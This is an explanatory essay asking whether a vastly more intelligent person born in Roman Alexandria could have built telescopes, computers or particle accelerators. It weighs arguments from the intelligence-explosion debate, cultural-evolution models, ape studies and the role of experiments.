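# Could greater intelligence alone have produced telescopes, computers and particle accelerators in the ancient world?

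## The thought experiment and its terms

This thought experiment is about what limits technology. Suppose a mind far better than any human's is born in Alexandria, a major port in Roman Egypt, around 100 CE. It has a normal body and lifespan, can learn whatever the city's teachers and books offer, and knows nothing of the future. What could it build? According to one line of argument, it could not build a telescope, a computer or a particle accelerator, however intelligent it was. Those instruments depend on materials, tools, measurements and skills that took people many centuries to accumulate and that intelligence alone does not provide.

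The argument grew out of a debate about the future of artificial intelligence, in which some writers expect an "intelligence explosion". Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, describes the hypothesis that artificial agents will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, improve at an accelerating rate, and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. Critics answered that invention takes more than intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly objected in *Thinkism* (2008) that the scenario confuses intelligence with work, and Kelly (2017) returned to the subject because audiences kept asking him whether much smarter machines would drive humans extinct. Ramez Naam, a software engineer, argued in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist, in the form of people who work together with software and huge stores of knowledge,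 and that they improve themselves without runaway growth. The philosopher Magnus Vinding quotes Naam at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024), and adds that people have always needed the latest tools to build the next ones. His later essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) lists telescopes and particle accelerators among the technologies that refine human knowledge and so lead to better technologies.

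None of these pieces works through the case of a genius in the ancient world, so this report builds it by applying their points to the past. The nearest thing to a direct statement comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher who denies that an intelligence explosion is possible. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes him on a "high-potential human" of 10,000 years ago. That person would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, would never have learned to read, and would have met little knowledge and few challenges. Chollet's example differs from the Alexandrian one because his prehistoric person's surroundings are so poor that the mind never develops. A gifted child in Alexandria could read Euclid, so whatever stops that child must lie mostly in what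 is available to them as an adult.

The forum post *against intelligence* also comes close to this thought experiment. It says that if intelligence were the key to modern science, the industrial revolution should have started in ancient Rome or Athens, not in "medieval" England and Prussia. The industrial revolution came some centuries after the medieval period. If Athenians and Englishmen were about equally clever, cleverness doesn't explain why England industrialised and Athens didn't, but that leaves open what a much cleverer Athenian would have done.

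### What the words mean

Much of the difficulty here comes from the word "intelligence". In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), Vinding distinguishes two senses of the word. One is an individual's cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, learning, memory and imagination, and the other is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It helps to use "intelligence" only for the first, and "goal-achieving ability" for what an agent can do with its mind, knowledge, tools and helpers combined. In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Jebari and Lundborg draw nearly the same distinction, calling an individual's cognitive capacity "intelligence" and the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts, "techne".

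Vinding was responding to a conversation that began with the claim "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, the claim is close to trivially true, because that ability includes making and using spears, fences and rifles. If it means cognitive ability, the claim looks false. As Vinding points out, a clever person without arms or legs would not escape a lion. The claim is persuasive because people can easily accept it in the broad sense and then use it in the narrow one.

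How someone defines greater intelligence can settle the Alexandrian question either way before they consider any evidence about antiquity, such as its furnaces or lenses. If they give the newborn a vastly greater ability to achieve goals, they have already assumed it can make a telescope, because an agent that couldn't would lack that ability. If they imagine only a better brain, and hold everything outside it fixed without saying so, they have ruled the telescope out by assumption.

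Separating the senses does not by itself favour the critics, though, because someone has to make the tools. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *against intelligence*, Yudkowsky mocks the saying that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". Vinding would reply that brains did not make the guns unaided either, because he regards the human brain as necessary for nearly all human purposes and sufficient for almost none. The two disagree about how much a given gain in intelligence increases the ability to achieve goals, which presumably depends on where and when the gain arrives. One speaker in the lion conversation suggested as much, saying that tools amplify how far an agent can get by being smarter than the competition. If so, the same mind would get further in a modern city than in a Roman one.

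"Far better" also needs defining. Vinding objects to measuring cognitive ability along a single axis, since a mathematical genius can be hopeless with people. The thought experiment can avoid this objection by raising every ability at once, so that the Alexandrian reasons, remembers, imagines and reads other people better than anyone alive. Including social skill strengthens the case for intelligence, because the Alexandrian might then persuade a governor to pay for a workshop.

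An air conditioner illustrates the difference between knowledge, tools and infrastructure. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky imagines showing somebody in 1517 the design of an air conditioner that works by compressing a gas. That person could not recognise it as a good way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. They lack knowledge, which is what a person has learned from others or from experience, including manual skill. Even if they took the design on trust, they would still lack the tools: a cylinder that fits its piston closely enough to hold pressure, and the machine that bores such cylinders. Infrastructure is the mines, furnaces, trade routes and trained labour that keep tools and materials coming. A prerequisite of a device is any material, tool, measurement or piece of knowledge without which nobody can make it. A sufficiently good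 mind in 1517 might have worked out the behaviour of gases for itself. It could not have produced a bored cylinder by reasoning alone, but it might have found a way to get one made, and much of the argument depends on whether it could have.

### Four versions of the case

People who argue about this often have different cases in mind without noticing. The case described at the start is the lone native, an otherwise ordinary person born in the city with a much better mind.

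The traveller, a favourite of novelists, is an ordinary person of today who arrives in ancient Alexandria with modern knowledge. This case changes knowledge but not intelligence. If the traveller fails to build a computer, that shows that knowing how was not enough in that workshop, but success wouldn't show whether a clever Alexandrian would have worked out how to build one.

In the smarter-population version, everybody has the better mind. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a forum post on the origins of civilisation, examines how far the timing of civilisation depended on the IQ of the species as opposed to other factors. It starts from the idea that humans would probably have developed civilisation earlier if they could easily solve the problems it poses. If that is right, a species that had always been smarter would not still have had Roman crafts in 100 CE, as the thought experiment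 assumes. Even if the change came overnight in 100 CE, a whole population would have advantages over the lone native, because its members could understand one another's ideas and carry on the work when one of them died.

Finally, the fast mind thinks both better and much more quickly. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster in a virtual world, where they have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He allows that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, which would still be a great deal. But *against intelligence* suggests that a machine as intelligent as the brightest person and thousands of times as fast might bring only limited improvements, in a small niche of problems. Both views rest on intuition rather than calculation. In Alexandria, forty working years at 1,000 times normal speed would amount to 40,000 years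 of thought. But the mind would wait what felt like nearly three years for a piece of glass that needs a day to cool, and it would have no computer on which to test ideas in the meantime.

"Intelligence alone" refers to the case of the lone native, the only one of these cases in which better thinking is the whole difference. The traveller also brings knowledge, the smarter population brings numbers, and the fast mind in effect has extra time. The lone native can still work with others, and may teach, write books, hire smiths and seek the support of officials. The materials and tools of 100 CE can also improve. If the native designs a better furnace and somebody builds it, the next project can use it. Without that allowance, the answer would be no by stipulation, and the question would be uninteresting.

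### Never, not in one lifetime, or no sooner

The claim that greater intelligence "would not yield" these instruments is just as ambiguous. One working instrument would count as yielding it, even if no industry followed, but the time allowed is unclear. The claim could mean that the instrument would never come, that it would not come within the native's lifetime, or that it would come no sooner than it did in history. Dutch spectacle-makers had the telescope by 1608. Physicists built the first particle accelerators around 1930, and engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s.

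"Never" is hard to defend. People of ordinary intelligence got from Roman Alexandria to the particle accelerator in a little over eighteen centuries, and a smarter person near the beginning would hardly have prevented that. The word makes sense only as a claim about what anyone could make with the tools and materials of 100 CE, without first improving them.

The claim "not in one lifetime" is much more modest, and it could be true even if the lone native had an enormous effect. The native might die without ever seeing a telescope but leave behind clearer glass, a correct theory of how light bends and a school of pupils who like to experiment. If one of the school's heirs then built a telescope in the year 400, the claim would still be true, though the telescope would have arrived twelve centuries earlier than it did.

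"No sooner than it happened" is the reading that would count most heavily against an intelligence explosion, and it needs the most proof. One would have to show both that the prerequisites had to come one after another and that a better mind could not have hurried them along. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky asks why, if people can only take their opportunities in sequence, a more powerful intelligence couldn't run through the sequence much faster. Elsewhere in the reply, discussing how long an AI would need to learn to control an unfamiliar body, he warns against inferring "so much is required that it slows things down a lot" from "some experience is required". The same warning applies to furnaces and lathes. But his question gives no reason to think that the sequence would have gone faster in any particular case. That depends on the instrument and on how many of its prerequisites were already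 available in Alexandria.

### What Alexandria had

Craftsmen in the Roman world already had gold, silver, copper, tin, lead, iron and mercury, and they made bronze and brass. They could cast bronze in fine detail, but iron was harder to work and good steel was scarce. Mediterranean smiths forged iron and generally did not melt it, so they had to make large iron parts by hammering and welding smaller pieces together.

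Glassworkers discovered glassblowing around the middle of the first century BCE, and by the end of the first century CE large-scale production had made glass a common material, much of it colourless or faintly blue-green. The trade already had a division of labour, with some sites making raw glass and workshops elsewhere shaping it. Workshops mostly made vessels, along with some window panes and mosaic tiles.

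The best evidence for ancient gearing is the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device from the second or first century BCE that divers found in a shipwreck off a Greek island. About thirty of its gears survive, and they modelled the motions of the Sun and the Moon. Hero of Alexandria, who probably worked in the first century CE, described gear trains, screws, presses and a hollow sphere that spun when steam escaped from it. The sphere drove no machinery. People and animals supplied most of the mechanical power, though water wheels ground grain and wind moved ships. Wood and charcoal provided heat.

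Mathematics was strong in geometry. A student in the city could learn Euclid's geometry, Archimedes' methods for areas and volumes, the theory of conic sections, and tables for solving triangles. Mathematicians had no algebraic notation or calculus. Everyday Greek numerals had no place value, though astronomers had borrowed Babylonian base-60 fractions, which did. Scholars had a geometry of vision and knew that light leaves a mirror at the same angle at which it arrives. They had noticed that light bends when it passes into water, but they had no correct law for how much.

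Scribes wrote on papyrus and copied every book by hand, so new ideas spread slowly and copyists could garble diagrams. But the city had a famous library, though its condition by then is uncertain, and the Museum, a community of scholars supported at public expense.

The last item is people. Historians have to infer from thin evidence how many of the empire's inhabitants farmed, but probably seven to nine in every ten worked on the land. The rest had to supply all the soldiers, officials, sailors, servants, builders and traders, as well as the metalworkers and glassblowers. The lone native would have been recruiting from this small group, nearly all of whom already had jobs.

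## The argument, and the evidence from unchanged brains

The case against the lone native has four premises, and they don't all support the same reading of the conclusion.

1. Each instrument needs prerequisites that antiquity lacked. An accelerator needs a good vacuum, for example, and nobody in 100 CE could produce one. Where this premise holds, nobody could have assembled the instrument from what the city's workshops already contained. That supports "never" only in its narrow sense, and leaves open how long the gap would take to close.

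2. Those prerequisites need others in turn. A vacuum pump, like an air conditioner, needs an accurately bored cylinder and so a machine to bore it. A long enough chain would make "not in one lifetime" plausible, but not "no sooner than it happened", since a better mind might get through it faster.

3. Some links require making and measuring, which thought cannot replace. Somebody has to melt the glass, let it cool and look through it. This sets a minimum time for each link, and if the minimum times add up to more than a working life, the native will not live to see the instrument. To get "no sooner" out of this premise, one would have to add that the people of the past were already working about as fast as the materials allowed.

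4. One mind cannot supply the labour and the specialised skill. This bears only on the native's own lifetime, since pupils and hired smiths can carry on afterwards.

The time between Alexandria and a later instrument can be divided into three parts: physical work that somebody had to do (W), thinking by people who were trying to solve the problem (H), and time when nobody was trying (I). A much better mind would shrink H. It might also remove a good part of I by seeing that a problem was worth working on, and it could reduce W, though not to zero, by choosing better experiments. The claim "not in one lifetime" requires only that the remaining W exceed about forty years. The claim "no sooner" requires that H and I were close to zero and that W could not be reduced, which is hard to believe of the fifteen centuries between the Roman glassblowers and the Dutch spectacle-makers.

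All four premises are claims about devices and workshops that someone could check case by case. The critics' main historical evidence is about brains and is more general.

### Brains that stayed the same

Human brains have hardly changed in the last 20,000 years, while technology has gone from stone blades to particle accelerators. Some earlier groups may even have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. Vinding attributes the technological progress to culture, arguing that early humans presumably had roughly our potential to learn language, science and mathematics but had nobody to teach them.

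Part of this argument is hard to dispute. If inborn intelligence stayed roughly constant, a rise in it cannot explain the progress from stone blades to particle accelerators.

As with Athens and industrial England, it doesn't follow that a large increase in intelligence would have had little effect. Suppose every field on a farm gets the same sunlight, and the harvest doubles after the farmer starts using manure. The farmer can conclude that sunlight didn't cause the increase, but not what twice the sunlight would do. No ancient city ever had a mind far beyond the human range, so the record of what ordinary minds did there can't show what such a mind would have achieved. Vinding doesn't claim that it can. In his response to the lion conversation, he rejects the suggestion that he thinks inborn differences in intelligence don't matter much, and calls them "clearly consequential in many contexts".

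In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the same history to argue the other way. He notes that people benefited from agriculture, science and computers but could never use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He argues that an AI able to use its gains to improve its own mind should therefore advance much faster than people did. But this is also a claim about changing something that stayed fixed throughout that history, so it needs separate evidence. It also has little bearing on the Alexandrian, whose brain would be as fixed as anyone else's.

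The word "unchanged" is also a problem because the evidence for it comes largely from skulls. In *The Social Learning Animal*, Kling quotes the evolutionary biologist Kevin Laland, who holds that human minds are "built by culture" as well as for it. Learning to read and to calculate with place-value numerals may improve people's reasoning as well as their knowledge. Average scores on IQ tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, much too quickly for genes to be the cause. If habits of reasoning count as cognitive abilities, cognitive abilities probably improved along with technology and may have contributed to it. Vinding's observation is therefore safe for inborn capacity but less certain for the abilities that adults actually had.

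Over the last few million years, however, the brains of human ancestors did keep growing. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky infers from this growth that extra brain was bringing increasing returns. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its oxygen, so natural selection would not have kept enlarging it unless the benefits outweighed that burden. But the benefit that matters to natural selection is more surviving children. A bigger brain could have provided that by making its owner better at learning from others, or at getting along with them, without making anyone much of an inventor. Stone tools changed extremely slowly for most of those millions of years.

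*How minimal is our intelligence?* addresses the narrower question of why cities appeared during the present warm period, which began about 12,000 years ago, but not during an earlier one, between about 130,000 and 110,000 years ago. The post argues that we don't need to suppose people became more intelligent in between. Cities required grain that people could store against bad years, and the best range of wild grains grew in the Fertile Crescent. According to the post, people could not easily live there during the earlier warm period because they still depended on fish for a fatty acid that the developing brain needs. A genetic change about 80,000 years ago let them make the acid from other foods. The post concludes that even with all of today's genes for intelligence, people 100,000 years ago would not have built cities much sooner.

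The post gives hardly any sources for this biology, so the details deserve caution. The form of the argument is sound, though, because greater intelligence won't get people a harvest much sooner if they live nowhere near the right plants. But the post is about intelligence within today's range, and this report's question is again about intelligence outside it.

### Know-how that nobody invented alone

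If better brains did not transform technology, the leading candidate for what did is cumulative culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, people survive partly through know-how and technology that they learn from others and that were developed by building on others' discoveries.

Arctic seal hunting shows how much know-how a simple-looking task can require. *Book Review*, an essay about *The Secret of Our Success* by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, quotes his description of the Inuit method. The hunter finds a breathing hole in snow-covered ice, smells it to check that a seal still uses it, and feels out its shape with a curved piece of caribou antler. They then cover the hole with snow, leave a small gap containing a bit of down, and wait for the down to move before driving in a harpoon about 1.5 metres long with a detachable tip. Hunters get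 the antler by shooting caribou with driftwood bows. It is hard to imagine even a very intelligent newcomer working all this out before starving.

Henrich had earlier tried to explain how a society could lose such knowledge in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they used only about two dozen kinds of tool. None were made of bone, although archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian deposits. Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to keep up its more difficult skills.

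His model is short enough to set out in full. In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person alive. A typical copy falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, because the skill is hard to learn. But copies vary, with a spread of β, and now and then a learner ends up better than the model. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. On Henrich's assumptions about the shape of the spread, the average change in skill per generation is

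Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. Skill improves if N is above a critical size, e^(α/β − 0.577), and decays if N is below it. For a skill with α/β = 8, the critical size is about 1,670 people.

In Henrich's model, learning ability matters as well as population size. A population of better learners would lose less in copying. Halving that loss, α, with everything else unchanged, reduces the critical size from about 1,670 people to about 31. In the model, then, a modest gain in how well everybody learns can have the same effect as an enormous increase in population.

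The lone native does worse, because only one person has the better mind. Suppose that 500 glassworkers practise a craft for which α/β is 8, and the native raises the best level of skill by 6β. After the native dies, the craft is still below its critical size and skill falls by about 1.2β per generation, so the whole gain is lost in five generations. These numbers are only an illustration of the premise about labour and skill. The native could fight the decay by writing manuals or designing gauges and moulds, which make a skill easier to copy and so reduce α, or by teaching the craft in several cities, which would raise N. Someone with an outstanding mind might well notice the problem and do all of these things.

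Field evidence that population size affects technology comes from the Pacific. In *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of tool that ten island societies used for fishing and gathering food from the sea, and compared the counts with estimates of population around the time of early European contact. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula had 13 kinds and some 1,100 people, while Hawaii had 71 kinds and some 275,000 people. The number of kinds therefore rose much more slowly than population, with Hawaii having 250 times as many people as Malekula but between five and six times as many kinds of tool. The relation was also loose. Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with about 8,000.

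Ten societies is a small sample, and Hawaii had almost sixteen times the population of the next largest. Larger islands may also offer more kinds of fishing. In *Causes of Toolkit Variation Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2005), Collard, Kemery and Banks compared 20 hunter-gatherer groups and found that the risk of running out of food predicted how elaborate their tools were, but population size did not. The anthropologist Dwight Read disputed the Tasmanian case in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), arguing that the islanders' simple tools were adequate for where they lived. If so, there may have been no failure of learning to explain.

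Vaesen, Collard and colleagues criticised the whole approach in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). They objected that Henrich's result depends on learners identifying and copying the best practitioner, whereas in many societies children learn mostly from their parents, so extra people add much less. They also pointed out that the favourable field studies tend to involve farming and fishing societies, and that the results for hunter-gatherers are mostly negative. Henrich and several colleagues replied that the theory concerns how many people exchange ideas, which a headcount measures badly. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. It seems safest to conclude that small, isolated groups can lose difficult skills, and that nobody knows how strongly technology depends on population size in general. Population size matters less for Alexandria,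 since the city was large and traded with most of the Mediterranean.

*Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory experiment in which people tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five. Each person had five tries, and the next person saw the last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. Across the chains, the wheels got faster, but later participants were no better than those at the start at predicting which of two wheels would be quicker.

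In another version, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but the wheels improved no more than before. The wheel's speed depends on both how close the weights sit to the axle and where the balance point lies at the start. People who inherited a theory about only one of these factors tended to neglect the other.

So a device can improve without anyone who works on it understanding it any better. That probably describes a lot of ancient metalwork and glassmaking, which means that much of the city's technical knowledge consisted of unwritten habits. The native would have to spend time at the furnaces to learn them. Understanding would still have helped in the experiment, since a participant who knew mechanics could have put the weights in nearly the right places on the first try and saved the chain most of its work. Five people of ordinary intelligence, working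 in turn, managed by trial and error because the wheel had so few adjustable parts.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Comparing humans with chimpanzees seems to provide the missing test of what much better brains can do. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and humans build rockets. Vinding and Yudkowsky both use this comparison but draw opposite conclusions from it.

Vinding describes the difference between chimpanzees and humans as "zero-to-one". Humans have symbolic language, which chimpanzees lack. Chimpanzees use sticks and stones, and even shape some tools, but only humans keep improving on their ancestors' inventions. He argues that a species can make each of these steps only once and can then only extend what it has, so no later mind will differ from humans in the way humans differ from chimpanzees.

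The native's neighbours in Alexandria were already on the human side of both steps. They had writing, and crafts that had been improved over centuries. They could also follow an explanation and act on it, so the native would not be like a human among apes. But Vinding's distinction does not limit what the native could achieve. On his scheme, everything after the first cumulative technology is a difference of degree, including the whole distance from a Roman glass bowl to a particle accelerator. This does not imply that a better mind would cross that distance slowly.

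The step may also be less all-or-nothing than "zero-to-one" suggests. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a forum post, lists many ways animals pass on what they learn during their lives, including teaching and imitation. It argues that passing on information is useful enough for evolution to have arrived at it repeatedly. Humans might then differ from other animals in how much they pass on and how accurately. If accumulation takes off once copying is good enough, as it does in Henrich's model, a difference of degree could still have produced a sudden result.

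Another forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, compares chimpanzees with leopards. If power rose in proportion to intelligence, chimpanzees should have some mastery over leopards, which are less intelligent. The author, who disclaims expertise, sees no sign of this and notes that leopards kill chimpanzees fairly often. This suggests that intelligence brings a large gain in power when it crosses a threshold, and little gain below or above it. A commenter quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their most empowering technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. "No more powerful" may be an exaggeration, given fire and spears, but the long delay shows that a human brain was not enough to produce the results people now credit to it.

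Yudkowsky's strongest evidence points the other way. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson (*Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*), he said that people have raised apes in human surroundings, and that the most famous of them, Kanzi, picked up remarkable skills as an infant by watching researchers try to teach his mother. But Kanzi did not become a scientist. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone without the right brain architecture "isn't really in the running".

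Kanzi was a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee. According to Mind Matters (2020), he communicated with a board of more than 300 symbols that stood for English words. The psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh had developed the system over many years. Kanzi had teachers, tools and a ready-made symbolic language. If surroundings were all that mattered, he should have achieved much more than he did.

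His surroundings were not quite those of a human child, though. According to an essay published by the National Humanities Center (2011), an infant ape's need to cling to its mother shapes its muscles, its hands and its level of arousal, and a human infant who spent its first years clinging would be unlikely to acquire human language. A different body leads to a different upbringing, even in the same house. This weakens the comparison a little, but it is still hard to believe that a bonobo would have taken up physics if its hands had been free.

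The ape studies establish that a good enough brain is necessary, which Vinding accepts and no critic needs to deny. They can't show how much a better brain than that would add. A person who learns to read gets a great deal more from a library, but learning to read ten times faster would not bring another gain of that size. Intelligence may work the same way, or there may be further thresholds that nobody has reached. In a written discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that he had once found the argument from human evolution fairly compelling. He became less convinced when he looked at the details, because a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human leap.

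### Is the environment the bottleneck?

Chollet goes further than Vinding. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes him as claiming that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". By environment he means upbringing, tools and the surrounding civilisation. He thinks these limit both how intelligent people become and what they can do with their intelligence. He also complains, in *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an unstated definition of intelligence.

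Chollet cites as evidence that children who grow up outside human society never develop human abilities. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky compares this with eyesight. The part of the brain that handles vision also fails to develop properly in an animal kept in the dark, yet nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. Brains evolved to rely on whatever was always present, and for human infants that included other people. This answers Chollet on where the ability comes from. The dispute hardly matters for the native, a child in Alexandria who has parents and teachers.

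Chollet also argues from exceptional people. If brains were what limited achievement, he says, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and gain extraordinary control over their surroundings, and mostly they don't. Yudkowsky answers that the most gifted people have brains almost exactly like everyone else's. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than normal, and it did not run ten thousand times faster. He compares Chollet's argument to concluding that no human can reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees have failed to build rockets.

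Vinding uses chess to dispute the idea that all humans are close together in ability. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating, a novice is at about 800, the best human rating ever is 2,882, and perfect play is estimated at around 3,600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfection than to the novice. But chess has a limit, because past a certain point there are no better moves to find. Nothing suggests that Roman glassmaking was near such a limit, so the narrow gap at the top of chess is weak evidence of how much a better mind could have achieved in a workshop.

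I think the evidence from exceptional people doesn't fully support either side. Chollet's observation supports a limited claim, that within the human range of intelligence, circumstances often matter more than extra talent. Yudkowsky's reply shows that this claim need not hold beyond that range, but he has not shown that it fails there.

The dispute over bottlenecks also mixes theory with work that depends on equipment. Crivello accepts that what people can do depends largely on the century they were born in, but holds that individual brains are the bottleneck at the frontier, where someone has to make the next discovery. His examples are Einstein, who discovered special relativity as a patent clerk while better-placed physicists did not, and Newton, who did some of his best work at his family's home in the countryside during a plague. Both are good examples of a mind making the difference,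 but both men were doing theory, which requires little more than paper and other people's results, so neither had to wait for someone to supply equipment.

Chollet wrote that nobody can raise an agent's intelligence indefinitely by tuning its brain alone, because mind, body and environment have to develop together. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum thread about his essay, scoffs that by this logic a faster processor would not speed up a computer unless the owner also bought a new keyboard and mouse. The analogy works for calculation, but less well for typing in a long book by hand, where a faster processor saves almost no time.

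Yudkowsky's best example against Chollet is the game of Go. People developed the art of Go over many generations, and even the most talented person could not have reinvented it alone and then beaten a professional. AlphaGo Zero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, learned the game in three days by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and surpassed every human player. One system thus ran through a long cumulative tradition very quickly, which the critics' picture makes hard to imagine. Yudkowsky also mentions a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online, which counts against any general rule that large groups outperform talented individuals.

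In both games, though, the rules are fully known, and AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because each took a moment and used up no materials. In the earlier division of time, nearly all of the work in Go is H, and W is close to zero. A glassworker who wants to know whether a new mixture will come out clear has to find the ingredients, fire the furnace and wait, with no set of rules that gives the answer in advance. How far the native could get at AlphaGo Zero's pace depends on how much of nature somebody can work out from existing observations.

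## What a better mind could learn without instruments

Kevin Kelly thinks that nobody gets far on existing observations alone. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a mind can solve a problem just by thinking about it smartly enough. His main examples come from medicine. He argues that no intelligence could find out how the human body works by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature, because the literature doesn't contain enough data. Someone has to run experiments to get the rest, and experiments on living things take what he calls calendar time, because a cell's metabolism goes at its own pace however fast the experimenter thinks. He thinks simulations don't remove the problem, because people still have to test them against the things they imitate.

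Kelly expects a superhuman AI to speed up science, but he denies that the results would be nearly instant. In terms of the earlier division of time, he claims that W never falls to zero. This is relevant to the claim "not in one lifetime" but not to the claim "no sooner than it happened".

*Think Twice* (2013), an essay replying to Kelly, asks how much data a given mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments have to go at the pace people are used to. It argues that a more intelligent agent needs less data, and mentions a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the respondents had presumably seen many pictures of Napoleon and could not have learned his face from those pixels alone. If they knew a thousand famous faces, picking out one of them takes only about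 ten bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

The essay's argument about experiments is stronger. It lists four ways to speed them up: run each one faster, make each more efficient, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. Running experiments in parallel on a large scale takes equipment, such as a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once. Choosing the most useful ones mostly takes judgement, and *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

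A gap that large is at least possible. Suppose a glassworker can think of 1,000 explanations for cloudy glass, one of which is right. Testing them one at a time could take 999 melts, or nearly three years at one melt a day. But if the glassworker can design each melt so that half of the remaining explanations predict clear glass and half predict cloudy, ten melts are enough. Even a perfect reasoner could not expect to do better, because a result that is only "clear" or "cloudy" cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining explanations. Real melts are messier, and the right explanation may not be on the list. Still, a better mind could save much furnace time as well as thinking time.

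Kelly himself writes in *Anachronistic Science*, a post on his blog The Technium, that Aristotle had the materials for simple experiments and could have measured thousands of things with the tools he had. Kelly thinks Aristotle lacked the mindset. So someone born in the Roman world who thought of doing controlled experiments could have measured a great deal with Roman tools before needing better ones.

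### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky makes a much bolder claim about how little data a mind might need. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he writes that by the third frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis under direct consideration, though it might still favor Newton's mechanics.

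Most of the piece is a story meant to make this believable. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. Over about seven weeks, they send 4,194,304 bits, which form a single picture. The next picture comes ten years later. By then, according to one of the two leading theories, the first picture is a projection of objects in five dimensions, and the second picture fits that theory. The third forces a major revision, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could give every webcam frame as much thought as this civilisation gives each picture.

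The story draws on an idealised method of reasoning called Solomonoff induction. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, starts by giving shorter programs more weight, then shifts weight towards hypotheses that predict the data well. Nobody could run it, because it needs infinite computing power, but it indicates how much a perfect reasoner could learn from a given set of observations. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near this limit. The laws of physics might fit in a program of some thousands of bits, while a webcam frame can hold millions. He would like to say that no mind will ever come close to the limit either, but he doesn't trust himself to say what a superintelligence couldn't do.

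The story is weak evidence, because its author chose a message that a neat theory would fit. Its physicists also start with modern mathematics, computers and centuries of experimental results. But Yudkowsky is right that people can have a theory's mathematics long before there is evidence for it. He points out that Riemann invented his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them. Greek mathematicians studied the ellipse about 1,800 years before Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and the native could have read their work.

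titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, investigated the falling apple in detail. titotal reads the passage as a stronger claim than its wording requires: that after three frames the superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list, and that one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass would make general relativity decently likely.

titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between frames, the marks near its centre shift more than those at its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. Three frames can show that it accelerates. After that the returns diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

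Newton's law says that any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant of nature. But two apples that fall side by side do not visibly approach each other. To a viewer who doesn't know about the Earth, that looks like evidence against the law. If each apple weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. titotal estimates the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger. Henry Cavendish did measure such an attraction in 1798, but he used lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance in an enclosure that kept out draughts.

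Other explanations fit the webcam's pictures just as well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. The correct explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in view. titotal then reveals that software containing neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's generated both pictures in the post, so any mind that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

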